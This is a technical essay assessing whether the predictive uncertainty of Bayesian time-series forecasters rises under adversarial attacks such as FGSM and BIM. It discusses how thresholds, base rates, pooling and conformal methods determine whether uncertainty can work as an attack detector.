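The calculations so far leave P2 open, because a forecaster's variance can rise, fall or stay the same on an attacked window. Dera and colleagues tested this by attacking trained forecasters of weather and power consumption with increasing strength and recording the average predictive variance at each step. The variance of their TRUST networks rose on both datasets. On the weather data, however, the rise became significant only after the attacks had multiplied the forecast error by roughly four to eight, and the variance of the other kinds of forecaster hardly changed.

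### The experiment

Dera and colleagues compared TRUST networks, which use moment propagation, with Bayes by Backprop, Monte Carlo dropout, DeepAR and an ordinary network that gives no uncertainty estimate. They built an LSTM and a GRU version of each, except DeepAR, which was only an LSTM. Each network forecast the next value of a single series, either temperature from a Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry dataset or power consumption from a public dataset. The temperature networks all had two layers of 30 hidden units, and the power networks all had four layers of 100.

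They measured uncertainty in four steps:

1. Run the clean test windows through the network and average the predictive variance.
2. Add Gaussian noise, FGSM or BIM to the test windows, starting weakly and increasing the strength.
3. At each strength, compute the SNR and the average variance, and subtract the clean average.
4. Find the point at which the variance is first significantly above its clean value, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level.

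The Wilcoxon test takes the paired differences between the variance with and without the perturbation and ranks them by absolute size. It then adds up the ranks of the increases and of the decreases and compares the two sums, which would be about equal if the perturbation had no consistent effect. With enough pairs, even a tiny but consistent rise is statistically significant, so a significant average rise is not enough to show that variance can be used to detect attacks.

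The table gives the RMSE of the LSTM networks. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it has about the same power as FGSM at ε = 0.2.

| Data | Network | Clean | Noise, 0.2 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | TRUST | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.199 |
| Weather | Bayes by Backprop | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.102 | 0.179 | 0.302 |
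| Weather | Dropout | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.091 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Weather | DeepAR | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.217 |
| Weather | Ordinary | 0.025 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.142 | 0.248 |
| Power | TRUST | 0.508 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 1.010 | 1.353 |
| Power | Bayes by Backprop | 0.511 | 1.172 | 0.937 | 1.315 | 1.973 |
| Power | Dropout | 0.500 | 1.012 | 0.844 | 1.143 | 1.666 |
| Power | DeepAR | 0.544 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 1.141 | 1.589 |
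| Power | Ordinary | 0.496 | 1.200 | 0.957 | 1.349 | 1.993 |

The weather errors are probably on the same 0-to-1 scale as the inputs, since an average error of 0.024 °C would be implausibly small. The power errors reach about 2, so they must be on a different scale, presumably kilowatts.

The TRUST-LSTM loses the least accuracy at the highest severity on both datasets. The advantage is less consistent among the GRUs, where dropout has a lower error than TRUST on the power data at ε = 0.05 (0.812 against 0.877). Moment propagation is also faster than sampling, though slower than an ordinary LSTM. On the weather test set, the TRUST-LSTM took 6.3 seconds, Bayes by Backprop 28.1 seconds and the ordinary LSTM 1.6 seconds.

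### Where the variance first rises

The next table shows how strong each perturbation had to be before the average variance of a TRUST network rose significantly, and how large the forecast error was by then.

| Network and data | Perturbation | SNR at first significant rise | Clean RMSE | RMSE at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-LSTM, weather | Gaussian noise | 8 dB | 0.024 | 0.063 |
| TRUST-LSTM, weather | FGSM and BIM | 8 dB | 0.024 | 0.2 |
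| TRUST-GRU, weather | Gaussian noise | 8 dB | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| TRUST-GRU, weather | FGSM and BIM | 14 dB | 0.028 | 0.11 |
| TRUST-LSTM, power | Gaussian noise | 18 dB | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| TRUST-LSTM, power | FGSM and BIM | 36 dB | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| TRUST-GRU, power | Gaussian noise | 30 dB | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| TRUST-GRU, power | FGSM | 16 dB | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| TRUST-GRU, power | BIM | 30 dB | 0.5 | 0.56 |

On the weather data, the attacks raise forecast error substantially before the variance rises. The LSTM's variance first rises at an RMSE of 0.2, which matches its error at ε = 0.2, the highest severity in the experiment. The two weaker severities raised its error from 0.024 to 0.058 and 0.105, but neither produced a significant rise in variance. The GRU's variance rose at a lower severity, about ε = 0.1, but an attack at ε = 0.05 could still double its error without a significant rise in variance.

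The LSTM's result is much more favorable on the power data. At an SNR of 36 dB, the perturbation is 1.6% of the signal's size, and the error has grown by about a fifth. We can estimate ε at this SNR from the GRU, whose error of 0.88 at 16 dB matches its error at ε = 0.05. This implies that a typical input value is about 0.32, so 36 dB corresponds to an ε of about 0.005, a tenth of the lowest severity in the error table. If a similar rise in uncertainty occurred in individual windows, an operator could learn of a weak attack before it did much harm.

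The large difference between the two datasets is hard to explain because the power networks are deeper and wider than the weather networks. The difference could come from the data, the architecture or both.

The variance from Bayes by Backprop and from dropout did not rise significantly under FGSM or BIM on either dataset. This is a clear failure of P2, since FGSM at ε = 0.2 multiplied the weather error of the Bayes by Backprop LSTM by 14. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lack of a rise, because Dera and colleagues averaged the variance over the whole test set, which should cancel most of that noise. On the power data, the variance of both methods did rise significantly under Gaussian noise, so it can respond to a disturbed input, but it did not rise significantly under attacks that damaged the forecasts more than the noise did.

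The paper's descriptions of DeepAR's results on the weather data appear to conflict. According to the text, DeepAR's variance increases under attack at 4 dB and below, but the caption of the corresponding figure lists it among the models whose variance does not rise significantly. The caption may refer only to weaker attacks. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because 4 dB corresponds to an ε of about 0.32 on this data, well above the highest severity in the error table. On the power data, DeepAR's variance did not rise significantly under either attack.

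Dera and colleagues give the SNR at which each rise becomes significant, but they don't give its size in the text. Their curves plot the variance minus its average on clean inputs, so the same rise on the plot could mean that the variance doubled for one network but grew by only a small percentage for another.

### Perturbation size or forecast damage

Ideally, uncertainty would rise with forecast error, so that an operator could tell a harmful attack from harmless noise of the same strength. The weather LSTM's variance instead seems to track the size of the perturbation. It first rises at 8 dB under both Gaussian noise and FGSM, although the error at that level is 0.063 under noise and 0.2 under FGSM.

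The three-reading forecaster shows how this can happen. With equally uncertain weights, its epistemic variance follows the sum of the squared readings. The upward attack raises that sum from 14.60 to 15.07, and the downward attack lowers it to 14.19. The two attacked sums average 14.63, which is 3ε² above the clean sum, the same average increase that random noise with a standard deviation of ε produces. So if attacks push forecasts up about as often as down, the average increase in variance depends only on the power of the perturbation, however well the attacker has aimed it.

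In this linear model, the average epistemic variance rises by a fraction 10^(−SNR/10), which is 16% at 8 dB, 4% at 14 dB and 0.03% at 36 dB. Individual windows can change much more than the average, in either direction. Like this model, TRUST networks treat all the weights in a vector as equally uncertain, because they store a single variance for each weight vector, but their later layers and gates make the full calculation more complicated.

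The model fits the weather LSTM, but it does not explain the other TRUST networks:

- The weather GRU's variance rose under attacks half the size of the noise needed to raise it. The attacks had still done more damage by then, with an error of 0.11 against 0.063.
- The power LSTM's variance rose under attacks an eighth the size of the noise. The errors at those points were similar, at 0.6 and 0.54, so its variance came closest to tracking harm.
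- The power GRU's variance rose under noise at 30 dB, but FGSM had to be five times as large to raise it.

The four networks show three contradictory patterns, so they don't establish a general rule about whether TRUST variance follows the size of a perturbation or the damage it does. The apparent match in the weather LSTM may also be partly due to the spacing between the tested strengths. If no strengths between 8 and 14 dB were tested, a rise at 9 dB under one perturbation would look the same as a rise at 12 dB under another.

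The weather errors suggest another reason why the attacks were hard to notice. FGSM at ε = 0.2 raised the TRUST-LSTM's error by 0.175, slightly less than ε. A temperature forecaster should follow the general level of its input, so adding 0.2 to every reading should raise the forecast by about 0.2. FGSM therefore did about as much damage as a uniform shift would have. If most of the network's sensitivities are positive, FGSM is itself close to a uniform shift, which makes the whole window warmer or colder without changing its shape. Such a window may look like ordinary weather from another part of the year, in which case P1 would fail before P2 became relevant.

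Gaussian noise does less harm than the attack because its changes partly cancel. At the same strength, noise added an error of about 0.058 to the weather LSTM's clean error (combining independent errors by their squares). The attack's effect was about three times as large, which matches the earlier arithmetic for a forecaster that weights about nine readings equally.

The loss used to generate the attacks favors a lower variance once the squared error exceeds the variance. The strong attacks may therefore have counteracted some of the rise in variance, although Dera and colleagues did not design them to keep it low.

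### Whether BIM is a different attack here

The experiment tests P2 against FGSM and BIM, which are nearly the same attack here because BIM's step size of 1 is much larger than ε. The first of BIM's 100 steps gives exactly the FGSM input. Later steps can only leave a value where it is or move it to the opposite end of its allowed range.

Suppose, for example, that ε is 0.1 and that changing one reading by +0.06 does the most damage, with less on either side. FGSM changes the reading by +0.1. The gradient there points back down, so the next BIM step moves the change to −0.1, where the gradient points up again. The attack keeps alternating between these two values and ends at −0.1 after 100 steps, which may do less damage than FGSM's +0.1. With a step size of 0.01, it would settle near +0.06.

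This assumes that the clipping rule limits the total change to ε, as BIM normally does. The rule Dera and colleagues print limits each step to ε and keeps the input between 0 and 1, but does not limit the total change. If many such steps had accumulated, BIM would have done much more damage than FGSM.

FGSM and BIM gave errors within 6% of each other in 53 of 54 comparisons across nine networks, three severities and two datasets. The exception was DeepAR on the weather data at ε = 0.1, where the error was 0.105 under FGSM and 0.161 under BIM. For the TRUST networks on the power data, BIM did less damage than its own first step in five of six comparisons, as expected from the jumping example. The loss also includes the variance, so a higher loss does not always mean a higher forecast error.

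In other studies, iterating the attack sometimes increased the damage. Mode and Hoque found BIM clearly more damaging than FGSM on their forecasters at the same ε. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. An ordinary network's accuracy on satellite images of aircraft was 45.4% under FGSM and 13.5% under BIM, but on traffic signs it was 28.8% and 28.4%. Similar damage from the two attacks therefore does not prove that the step size was too large, although a close match is expected when α = 1.

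BIM and FGSM do nearly the same damage, so the rise in TRUST variance under BIM is weak evidence about finer iterative attacks. The similar damage also makes the power GRU's results puzzling, because its variance rose at 30 dB under BIM but only at 16 dB under FGSM. Chance is one possible explanation. Dera and colleagues test each strength separately and describe no correction for repeated testing, so a significant rise at a weak attack strength may be a false positive. Repeating the experiment with newly trained networks would show how stable these thresholds are.

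### Why propagated variance might respond

Dera and colleagues believe that moment propagation carries information about the data's strong and weak features to the output. In their account, the variance of the weights acts as a filter that scales input features by importance. When noise or an attack corrupts those features, the filtering increases the predictive variance.

The experiment does not test this explanation. TRUST differs from Bayes by Backprop in at least three ways:

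- TRUST calculates the variance through the layers, while Bayes by Backprop estimates it from 20 samples.
- TRUST learns one variance for each weight vector, while Bayes by Backprop learns one for each weight.
- TRUST's training fits the propagated variance to the squared forecast errors, while the sample variance of Bayes by Backprop measures only the disagreement between draws.

Any of these could explain the different results. The second also makes the filtering explanation less convincing. If all the weights in a vector share a variance, that variance cannot distinguish an important feature from the others the vector multiplies. The variance can still differ between hidden units, so some filtering remains possible.

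DeepAR's training also fits a variance to the forecast errors, but its weights are fixed. Its weak response suggests that fitting the variance to errors is not enough by itself. This does not show that propagation is necessary, since a network with uncertain weights and a fitted variance might respond even if it used sampling instead.

A direct test would be to draw random weights from a trained TRUST network's learned distribution and compute the variance of the resulting forecasts. If this sampled variance rose under attack as much as the propagated variance, the learned weights would explain the rise. If it stayed flat, the propagation calculation, including its approximations, would contribute to the rise. The earlier tanh example shows that propagation does not guarantee a rise.

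Dera and colleagues also tested networks that classify time series, and the results fit the idea of extra sensitivity to attacks somewhat better. On a traffic dataset, the TRUST-LSTM's variance rose at 23 dB under attack but only at −8 dB under Gaussian noise, so the noise had to be about 35 times as large. But by the time the variance rose under untargeted attacks, accuracy had fallen from 87% to about 31%. On heartbeat recordings, the variance rose much earlier under untargeted attacks, at 36 dB, when accuracy had fallen from 93% to about 84%. Bayes by Backprop and dropout again showed no significant rise under attack.

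### Evidence from image classifiers

Early work on image classifiers found that the same sampling methods do become more uncertain under attack. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) trained four Bayesian networks to recognize handwritten digits. One used Bayes by Backprop, and another used dropout. A third modeled correlations between the weights in a layer. The fourth used probabilistic backpropagation, which passes means and variances from layer to layer much as TRUST does.

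Rawat and colleagues attacked each network with FGSM, using 100 draws of the weights to compute the gradient, and measured uncertainty in three ways. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average class probabilities, which is high when several classes are about equally likely. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual draws, and it measures how much the draws disagree. The variation ratio is the share of draws that do not predict the most common class. If 70 of 100 draws classify an image as a 3, the ratio is 0.3.

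All three measures rose as the attacks grew stronger, even when Rawat and colleagues built the attacks on a separate, ordinary network. Gaussian noise produced a similar rise, although accuracy fell more slowly, with a large drop only at standard deviations of 0.5 or more. As with the weather LSTM, uncertainty seemed to depend more on how far the input had moved than on how much the change had harmed the predictions. Rawat and colleagues concluded that the networks register adversarial images as lying away from the training data.

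These results suggest that moment propagation is not necessary, since the sampling methods responded too. They offer some support for the weaker claim that it helps, because the propagating network's uncertainty rose sharply at very small perturbations. But the same network gave confident predictions for some images of pure noise, so its uncertainty did not rise with every departure from the data.

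The difference between image classifiers and forecasters may come from the task. To change a classifier's answer, an attack has to push the image across the boundary between two classes. Near the boundary, small differences between draws of the weights lead to different answers, so uncertainty tends to rise. A forecast can move gradually from 2.3 to 2.5 kW without crossing a boundary, and the forecasts from all the draws may move together. The two experiments also differ in architecture, attack and number of draws, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the task.

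Rawat and colleagues also measured the average distance from altered images to their nearest neighbors in the training set. The forecasting experiment lacks this check, and the same measurement on forecasting windows would test P1 directly. If attacks barely increased the distance, a flat variance would be unsurprising.

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, used epistemic uncertainty to detect attacks on radar images. Their Bayesian networks identify ten types of military vehicle. The attack adds one to three small radar reflectors, called scatterers, to a vehicle so that a classifier mistakes it for another type. It cut classification accuracy from about 97% to between 8% and 48%, depending on the classifier and the number of scatterers.

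Ye and colleagues computed the mutual information for each image and tested the method on 500 clean and 500 attacked images for each number of scatterers. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of clean images, they detected 66% to 86% of the attacks. When they allowed 20%, they detected 81% to 92%. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random attacked image scores above a random clean one, was close to 0.9 in every test.

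This is stronger evidence than a rise in the average because it shows how often individual attacked inputs stand out. The result may not carry over to FGSM and BIM on forecasters, because a few scatterers make large changes to small parts of an image, while FGSM makes a small change to nearly every value. A closer equivalent in forecasting would be an attacker who makes large changes to one or two readings.

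Pang and colleagues also suggest that a Bayesian network's uncertainty could warn of attacks. They report how attacks affect the networks' accuracy but not their uncertainty, so the results do not test this suggestion.

### What studies of other forecasters measure

Many studies of attacks on forecasters are designed to measure error, so they provide little evidence about P2. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six large forecasters that other groups had pretrained on data from many domains, using eight datasets that covered electricity, traffic, weather, sales and other fields. Their gradient attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps and keeps the total change within a limit, as BIM does. They ran 300 steps with a step size of 0.05, for nominal severities between 0.25 and 1, so the attack could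 search between the limits as well as at them. They scaled the severities by the variance of each input, so the values are not comparable with those Dera and colleagues used.

The damage varied widely between models. Averaged over attack strengths, PGD increased TimesFM's error on solar power data by about 49 times its clean value, while Moirai's error roughly doubled. Longer inputs made forecasts more accurate on clean data but gave the attacker more readings to alter. When PGD could alter half the readings, extending the input from 128 to 512 time steps raised the error more than sevenfold.

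Three of the six models, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, output distributions. Zhang and colleagues could have measured how the spread of these distributions changed under attack, but they report no variances or interval widths. Chronos and TabPFN-TS also convert values into discrete categories, which prevents standard gradient attacks, so only Moirai has both a predictive distribution and PGD results. TimesFM, the model that PGD damaged most, gives only point forecasts, so it has no predictive spread that could signal an attack.

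Zhang and colleagues do report the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates a whole predictive distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

Here F is the cumulative distribution of the forecast, x is the value that occurs, and the indicator 1{x ≤ z} is 1 when z is at least x and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The score depends on the distribution's position and width, so a change in CRPS does not show which of them changed.

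The hand-worked attack, which raised the forecast error from 0.10 to 0.26 kW, illustrates the problem. If the forecast is a normal distribution whose standard deviation stays at 0.2 kW, the CRPS rises from 0.066 to 0.165. If the attack also widens the standard deviation to 0.3 kW, the CRPS rises to 0.155 instead. That 50% increase in spread could make a useful alarm, but it changes the final CRPS by only about 6%. On the electricity data, PGD raised Moirai's absolute error by 31% and its CRPS by 35%, and we cannot tell from these two figures whether its spread grew.

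Other studies of probabilistic forecasters leave a similar gap. The attack in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) is designed to shift the mean forecast as far as possible. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) scores attacks with the weighted quantile loss, which, like CRPS, combines errors in position and width. For load forecasting, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use interval width to choose when to attack, rather than to measure how the attack changes it. The attacker in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) maximizes squared error while avoiding a separate detector.

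The missing measurement would also matter for prognostics, which forecasts how long a machine can keep running before it fails. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) proposes lowering the estimated remaining life when the predictive uncertainty is high, so that operators schedule maintenance earlier. The rule is meant to prevent late predictions, not to detect attacks. If an attack on the sensor data raised the uncertainty, the operator would pay for an unnecessary early repair. If the attack lengthened the estimated life and left the uncertainty low, the operator might run the machine until it failed.

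## Turning uncertainty into an alarm

Dera and colleagues' significance tests compare averages over a whole test set, but an operator has to judge each window as it arrives. Premise P3, that the rise in uncertainty stands out from ordinary variation, therefore has to hold for individual windows. Whether it does depends on how much uncertainty varies without an attack and on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

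### Setting a threshold

The simplest detector works in four steps:

1. Set aside some clean windows and keep them out of the forecaster's training data.
2. Score each of these windows by the uncertainty of its forecast.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and place the threshold so that only this share of the clean scores lies above it.
4. Score every new window and raise an alarm if its score is above the threshold.

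Keeping the clean windows separate from the training data matters because models fit their training data too closely. In a March 2026 blog post, Statnett, Norway's grid operator, compared ways of building 80% prediction intervals from past forecast errors. Intervals based on training errors contained 74% of new values, compared with 80% for those based on errors from unseen data. A threshold based on training scores could be too low for the same reason.

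Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, turn the comparison with clean scores into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of clean windows. With 999 clean windows and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector raises an alarm if no more than nine clean scores equal or exceed the new one. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% threshold needs at least 99 clean windows.

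The method keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below the chosen rate, whatever the score measures, as long as the clean windows and the new one are exchangeable. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data collected over time often violate this condition. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a score made of random numbers would satisfy it, although such a score cannot tell attacks from clean data.

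A very strict threshold depends on very few windows. In *Uncertainty-Aware Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Wiessner, Bezirganyan and colleagues (2024) set the threshold for an LSTM that reconstructs its input at the 99.9% quantile of the training scores. With 1,000 scores, the highest one or two would determine it. They also acknowledge that the training data may contain anomalies, which can cause the detector to miss similar ones later.

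### From an average shift to a detection rate

The detection rate is the share of attacked windows that raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random attacked window scores above a random clean one. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) uses AUROC to measure how well an uncertainty estimate separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

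Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and an attack shifts that distribution up by half a standard deviation. Over 1,000 attacked windows, the standard error of the average is about 0.032 standard deviations, so the shift is about 16 standard errors. No significance test would miss it. But the AUROC is only

Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.64

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average. This is still 1.83 above the attacked average, so the detector catches only 3.4% of attacked windows.

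The next table repeats the calculation for larger shifts. The last column assumes that one window in 1,000 is attacked.

| Shift (standard deviations) | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% | 1 in 300 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 1 in 110 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 1 in 28 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 1 in 14 |

A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss more than 60% of attacks at an acceptable false-alarm rate, because the AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no operator would accept. *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series* (2025), which uses uncertainty to tell artificial series from real ones, reports both the AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Experiments on attacked forecasters should also report both.

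An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacks tend to lower the score. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) allows for this by scoring attacks on image classifiers twice, once assuming they raise uncertainty and once assuming they lower it. Epistemic measures did worse than aleatoric and total ones, although epistemic uncertainty is supposed to respond to unfamiliar inputs. An operator who does not know the direction in advance can use two thresholds, one for unusually high scores and one for unusually low ones. Splitting the 1% false-alarm rate equally between them lowers the detection rate for the half-deviation shift from 3.4% to 2.0%.

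### Base rates

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. If one window in 1,000 is attacked and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a million windows produce about 9,990 false alarms. With the half-standard-deviation shift in the uncertainty score, the detector catches only 34 of the 1,000 attacked windows. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms for each real one.

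An hourly forecaster produces 8,760 windows a year. Its operator would investigate about 88 false alarms a year and catch an attacked window about once every three years. A utility with thousands of hourly series would face hundreds of false alarms a day.

Raising the threshold only slightly increases the share of alarms that are real, because it also reduces the detection rate. If the operator cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the detector catches only 0.5% of the attacked windows, and about one alarm in 210 is real instead of one in 300. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that it is still unclear how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

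Another approach is to control the expected share of alarms that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of m windows and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most (k/m) times the target share. It then flags the k windows with the smallest p-values. On a dataset of space shuttle readings, with a target of 20%, the procedure found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

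Those anomalies were easy to distinguish, but a weak uncertainty signal would give a very different result. Suppose the operator tests 1,000 windows with the same 20% target and only one is attacked. To be flagged on its own, that window needs a p-value of at most 0.0002. A p-value that low requires at least 4,999 clean windows, or about seven months of hourly data, and the attacked window would have to score above nearly all of them. With the half-deviation shift, this would happen about 0.1% of the time, so the procedure would keep its alarms trustworthy mainly by raising very few.

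### Pooling over windows

An operator who can wait for more data can average the scores of many windows. Averaging 50 independent scores reduces the random variation by a factor of √50, or about seven, while an attack on all 50 windows still shifts the average by as much as it shifts each score. A shift of half a standard deviation in each score therefore becomes a shift of 3.5 standard deviations in the average, and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 3.4% to about 89%.

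Forecast windows usually overlap, which removes much of this advantage. If readings are hourly and a new 24-reading window starts every hour, consecutive windows share 23 readings. If a window's score also behaves like an average of 24 independent contributions, one per reading, then 50 consecutive windows contain about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and the detection rate is only about 6%. An operator who treated the windows as independent would also set the threshold too low and get a false alarm on about 30% of clean batches. Fifty non-overlapping windows would share no readings but would take 50 days to collect.

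Tests on image classifiers show how well pooling can work when the inputs are independent. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a clean reference set, using the spread of the classifier's internal features and their sensitivity to small random noise. It sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together, splitting them again and recomputing the difference. In one experiment, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined test detected essentially every batch of ten attacked images. An earlier test, which mainly compares average features, detected 29% of such batches and 83% of batches of 50.

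Attacks that affect only part of a batch are harder to detect. In batches of 50 images, the combined test's detection rate was 90% when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% when 20% were. In the forecasting example, the detection rate also falls, from 89% to about 5%, if only 20% of the 50 independent windows are attacked.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that harmless changes in the data can set off their test. With time series, shuffling also breaks up neighboring windows, which makes the average look less variable than it is. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) instead uses a wild bootstrap, a resampling method designed for dependent data. This gives a more realistic threshold but cannot add the information that overlapping windows lack.

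A cumulative test avoids having to choose a batch size. One common version keeps a running total:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.25)

Here zₜ is the uncertainty score in standard deviations from its clean average. The total tends to fall back to zero on clean data and grows by an average of 0.25 per window under the half-deviation attack. If the scores are independent and the alarm limit is 8.6, a false alarm occurs about once in 1,000 clean windows, and the test detects a continuous attack after an average of about 31 windows. A single-window threshold with the same false-alarm rate would take about 210 windows.

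The cumulative test works best against sustained attacks. In this example, if an attacker alters fewer than half the windows and spreads them evenly, the total tends to fall. A long holiday or a change in season can also push the total over the limit without an attack.

### What breaks a fixed threshold

The examples so far assume that the distribution of clean scores never changes, but in a time series it often does. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Engineering Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction at Uber*, forecast daily trips in eight North American cities. In every city, New Year's Eve had the largest predictive standard deviation of six US holidays. The uncertainty was high without any attack on the data, because trips that day are hard to predict.

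A few such days can cause a large share of the false alarms. Suppose uncertainty is two standard deviations above normal on ten holidays a year, and the operator has set the threshold to flag 1% of windows on ordinary days. The detector would flag about 37% of the windows on those holidays, which would account for about half of the year's false alarms.

Conditions can also change within a day. Statnett forecasts the flow of balancing power through undersea cables between Norway and Denmark. When the cables have little spare capacity, the possible flows lie in a narrow range and the forecasts are accurate. When both directions are open and prices on the two sides are similar, the flow is much harder to predict. A good prediction interval should widen in those hours, so a fixed threshold would flag some of them as suspicious.

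The right threshold also depends on the forecast horizon. If an hourly forecaster models each value as the last one plus independent, constant-variance noise, its predictive variance is 24 times as large a day ahead as an hour ahead. A single threshold for all horizons would mostly flag the longest ones.

Quiet periods can instead cause the detector to miss attacks. Wiessner and colleagues trained their model on a sine wave and then halved its amplitude for part of a test series. For most input lengths they tested, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both fell, whereas doubling the amplitude generally raised them. If a calm season lowers the normal score by one standard deviation, an attack that raises it by half a standard deviation still leaves it below its year-round average, and the 1% threshold catches only about 0.2% of attacked windows. Volatile periods can also hide attacks, including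 those that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues time by interval width.

### Thresholds that adapt

A rolling threshold is calculated from recent scores only, for example as the 99% quantile of the last 30 days. It follows gradual seasonal changes without a model of them, but it reacts late to sudden changes. Statnett tested prediction intervals based on the errors in the previous 20 quarter-hours. During one quiet spell, the forecasts became almost perfect at about 06:30, but the intervals did not narrow until about 11:30. Over the whole test period, these intervals contained 56% of the observed values instead of the intended 80%. A rolling threshold on uncertainty would have a similar lag, causing false alarms when a volatile period begins and missing attacks just after it ends.

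A rolling threshold can also adapt to the attack itself. If an attack raises every score by three standard deviations, a 1% threshold might initially catch 75% of attacked windows. With an hourly forecaster and a 30-day history, attacked windows make up 5% of the history after 36 hours, which raises the threshold enough to cut the detection rate to about 20%. The rate falls to 2% after 15 days and to 1% after 30 days, the same rate at which the detector normally flags clean windows.

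*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes the same effect in general terms. When outliers with high scores enter the reference data, the false-alarm rate usually falls below its target, and the test detects fewer new outliers. Outliers with low scores can have the opposite effect. An attacker who lowers the forecaster's uncertainty for several weeks might therefore lower the threshold and cause many false alarms later, which could lead operators to ignore the detector.

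Leaving flagged windows out of the history slows this adaptation, but undetected attacked windows still enter it. This exclusion also removes the highest clean scores, so the threshold gradually becomes too low. It is safer to keep a fixed set of trusted windows alongside the rolling history and alert the operator if the thresholds computed from the two diverge. The alert would not show whether seasonal change or an attacker had caused the divergence, but it would prevent a sustained attack from shifting the rolling threshold unnoticed.

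Conditioning on the calendar and the horizon avoids the lag. For example, the detector can compare a day-ahead forecast for a Monday evening only with earlier day-ahead forecasts for Monday evenings. This leaves fewer clean scores in each group. A 1% threshold needs at least 99 windows per group, and a forecaster that makes one forecast a day would take 99 years to collect that many for New Year's Eve. Combining similar series, such as trips in different cities, would help, although cities share the same holidays and often the same shocks.

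A model can share information across conditions instead of splitting the data into groups. In Statnett's comparison, the best intervals came from decision trees that estimated the low and high quantiles of the flow directly from features such as cable capacity. These intervals contained 80% of the observed values with an average width of 151 MW, compared with 175 MW for a constant-width method with the same coverage. A detector could similarly estimate the normal uncertainty from such features and raise an alarm only when the actual uncertainty is well above it. The features would have to come from a source that the attacker cannot alter. If the detector relied on weather data that an attacker could forge, a false storm warning could raise the alarm threshold during an attack.

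*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) combines rolling and conditional thresholds by giving each past score a weight between 0 and 1. The method learns weights that favor past periods whose errors had a similar distribution. On a periodic signal, the weights rise and fall with the cycle. The paper applies the method to forecast errors, but it can also use other anomaly scores.

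The false-alarm rate is then at most the chosen rate α plus a penalty. The penalty is a weighted average of how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score swapped places with each past one. Giving more weight to comparable periods keeps the penalty small. But the total weight W also limits how strict the threshold can be, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(W + 1). If the weights shrink by a constant factor with age, a 1% threshold requires them to take at least about 68 steps to halve, so a very strict detector cannot discount old data quickly. Martinez Gil and colleagues also assume that past data are mostly free of anomalies, which a long attack would violate.

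### Checking the outcome afterwards

All of these alarms can be raised before the outcome is known. A later check raises an alarm if the observed value falls outside the prediction interval. Uber used this check to look for outages and unusual behavior in millions of metrics, in a system that Zhu and Laptev described in 2017. The system could compute an interval for each metric within ten milliseconds.

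On 100 hand-labeled metrics, the check found all 17 real anomalies with a precision of 80.95%, which implies 21 alarms, four of them false. The result is encouraging, but anomalies made up 17% of the sample, and the same error rates would give lower precision if anomalies were rarer. The check raised false alarms on about 5% of the 83 normal metrics, so if only one case in 1,000 were anomalous, about one alarm in 50 would be real.

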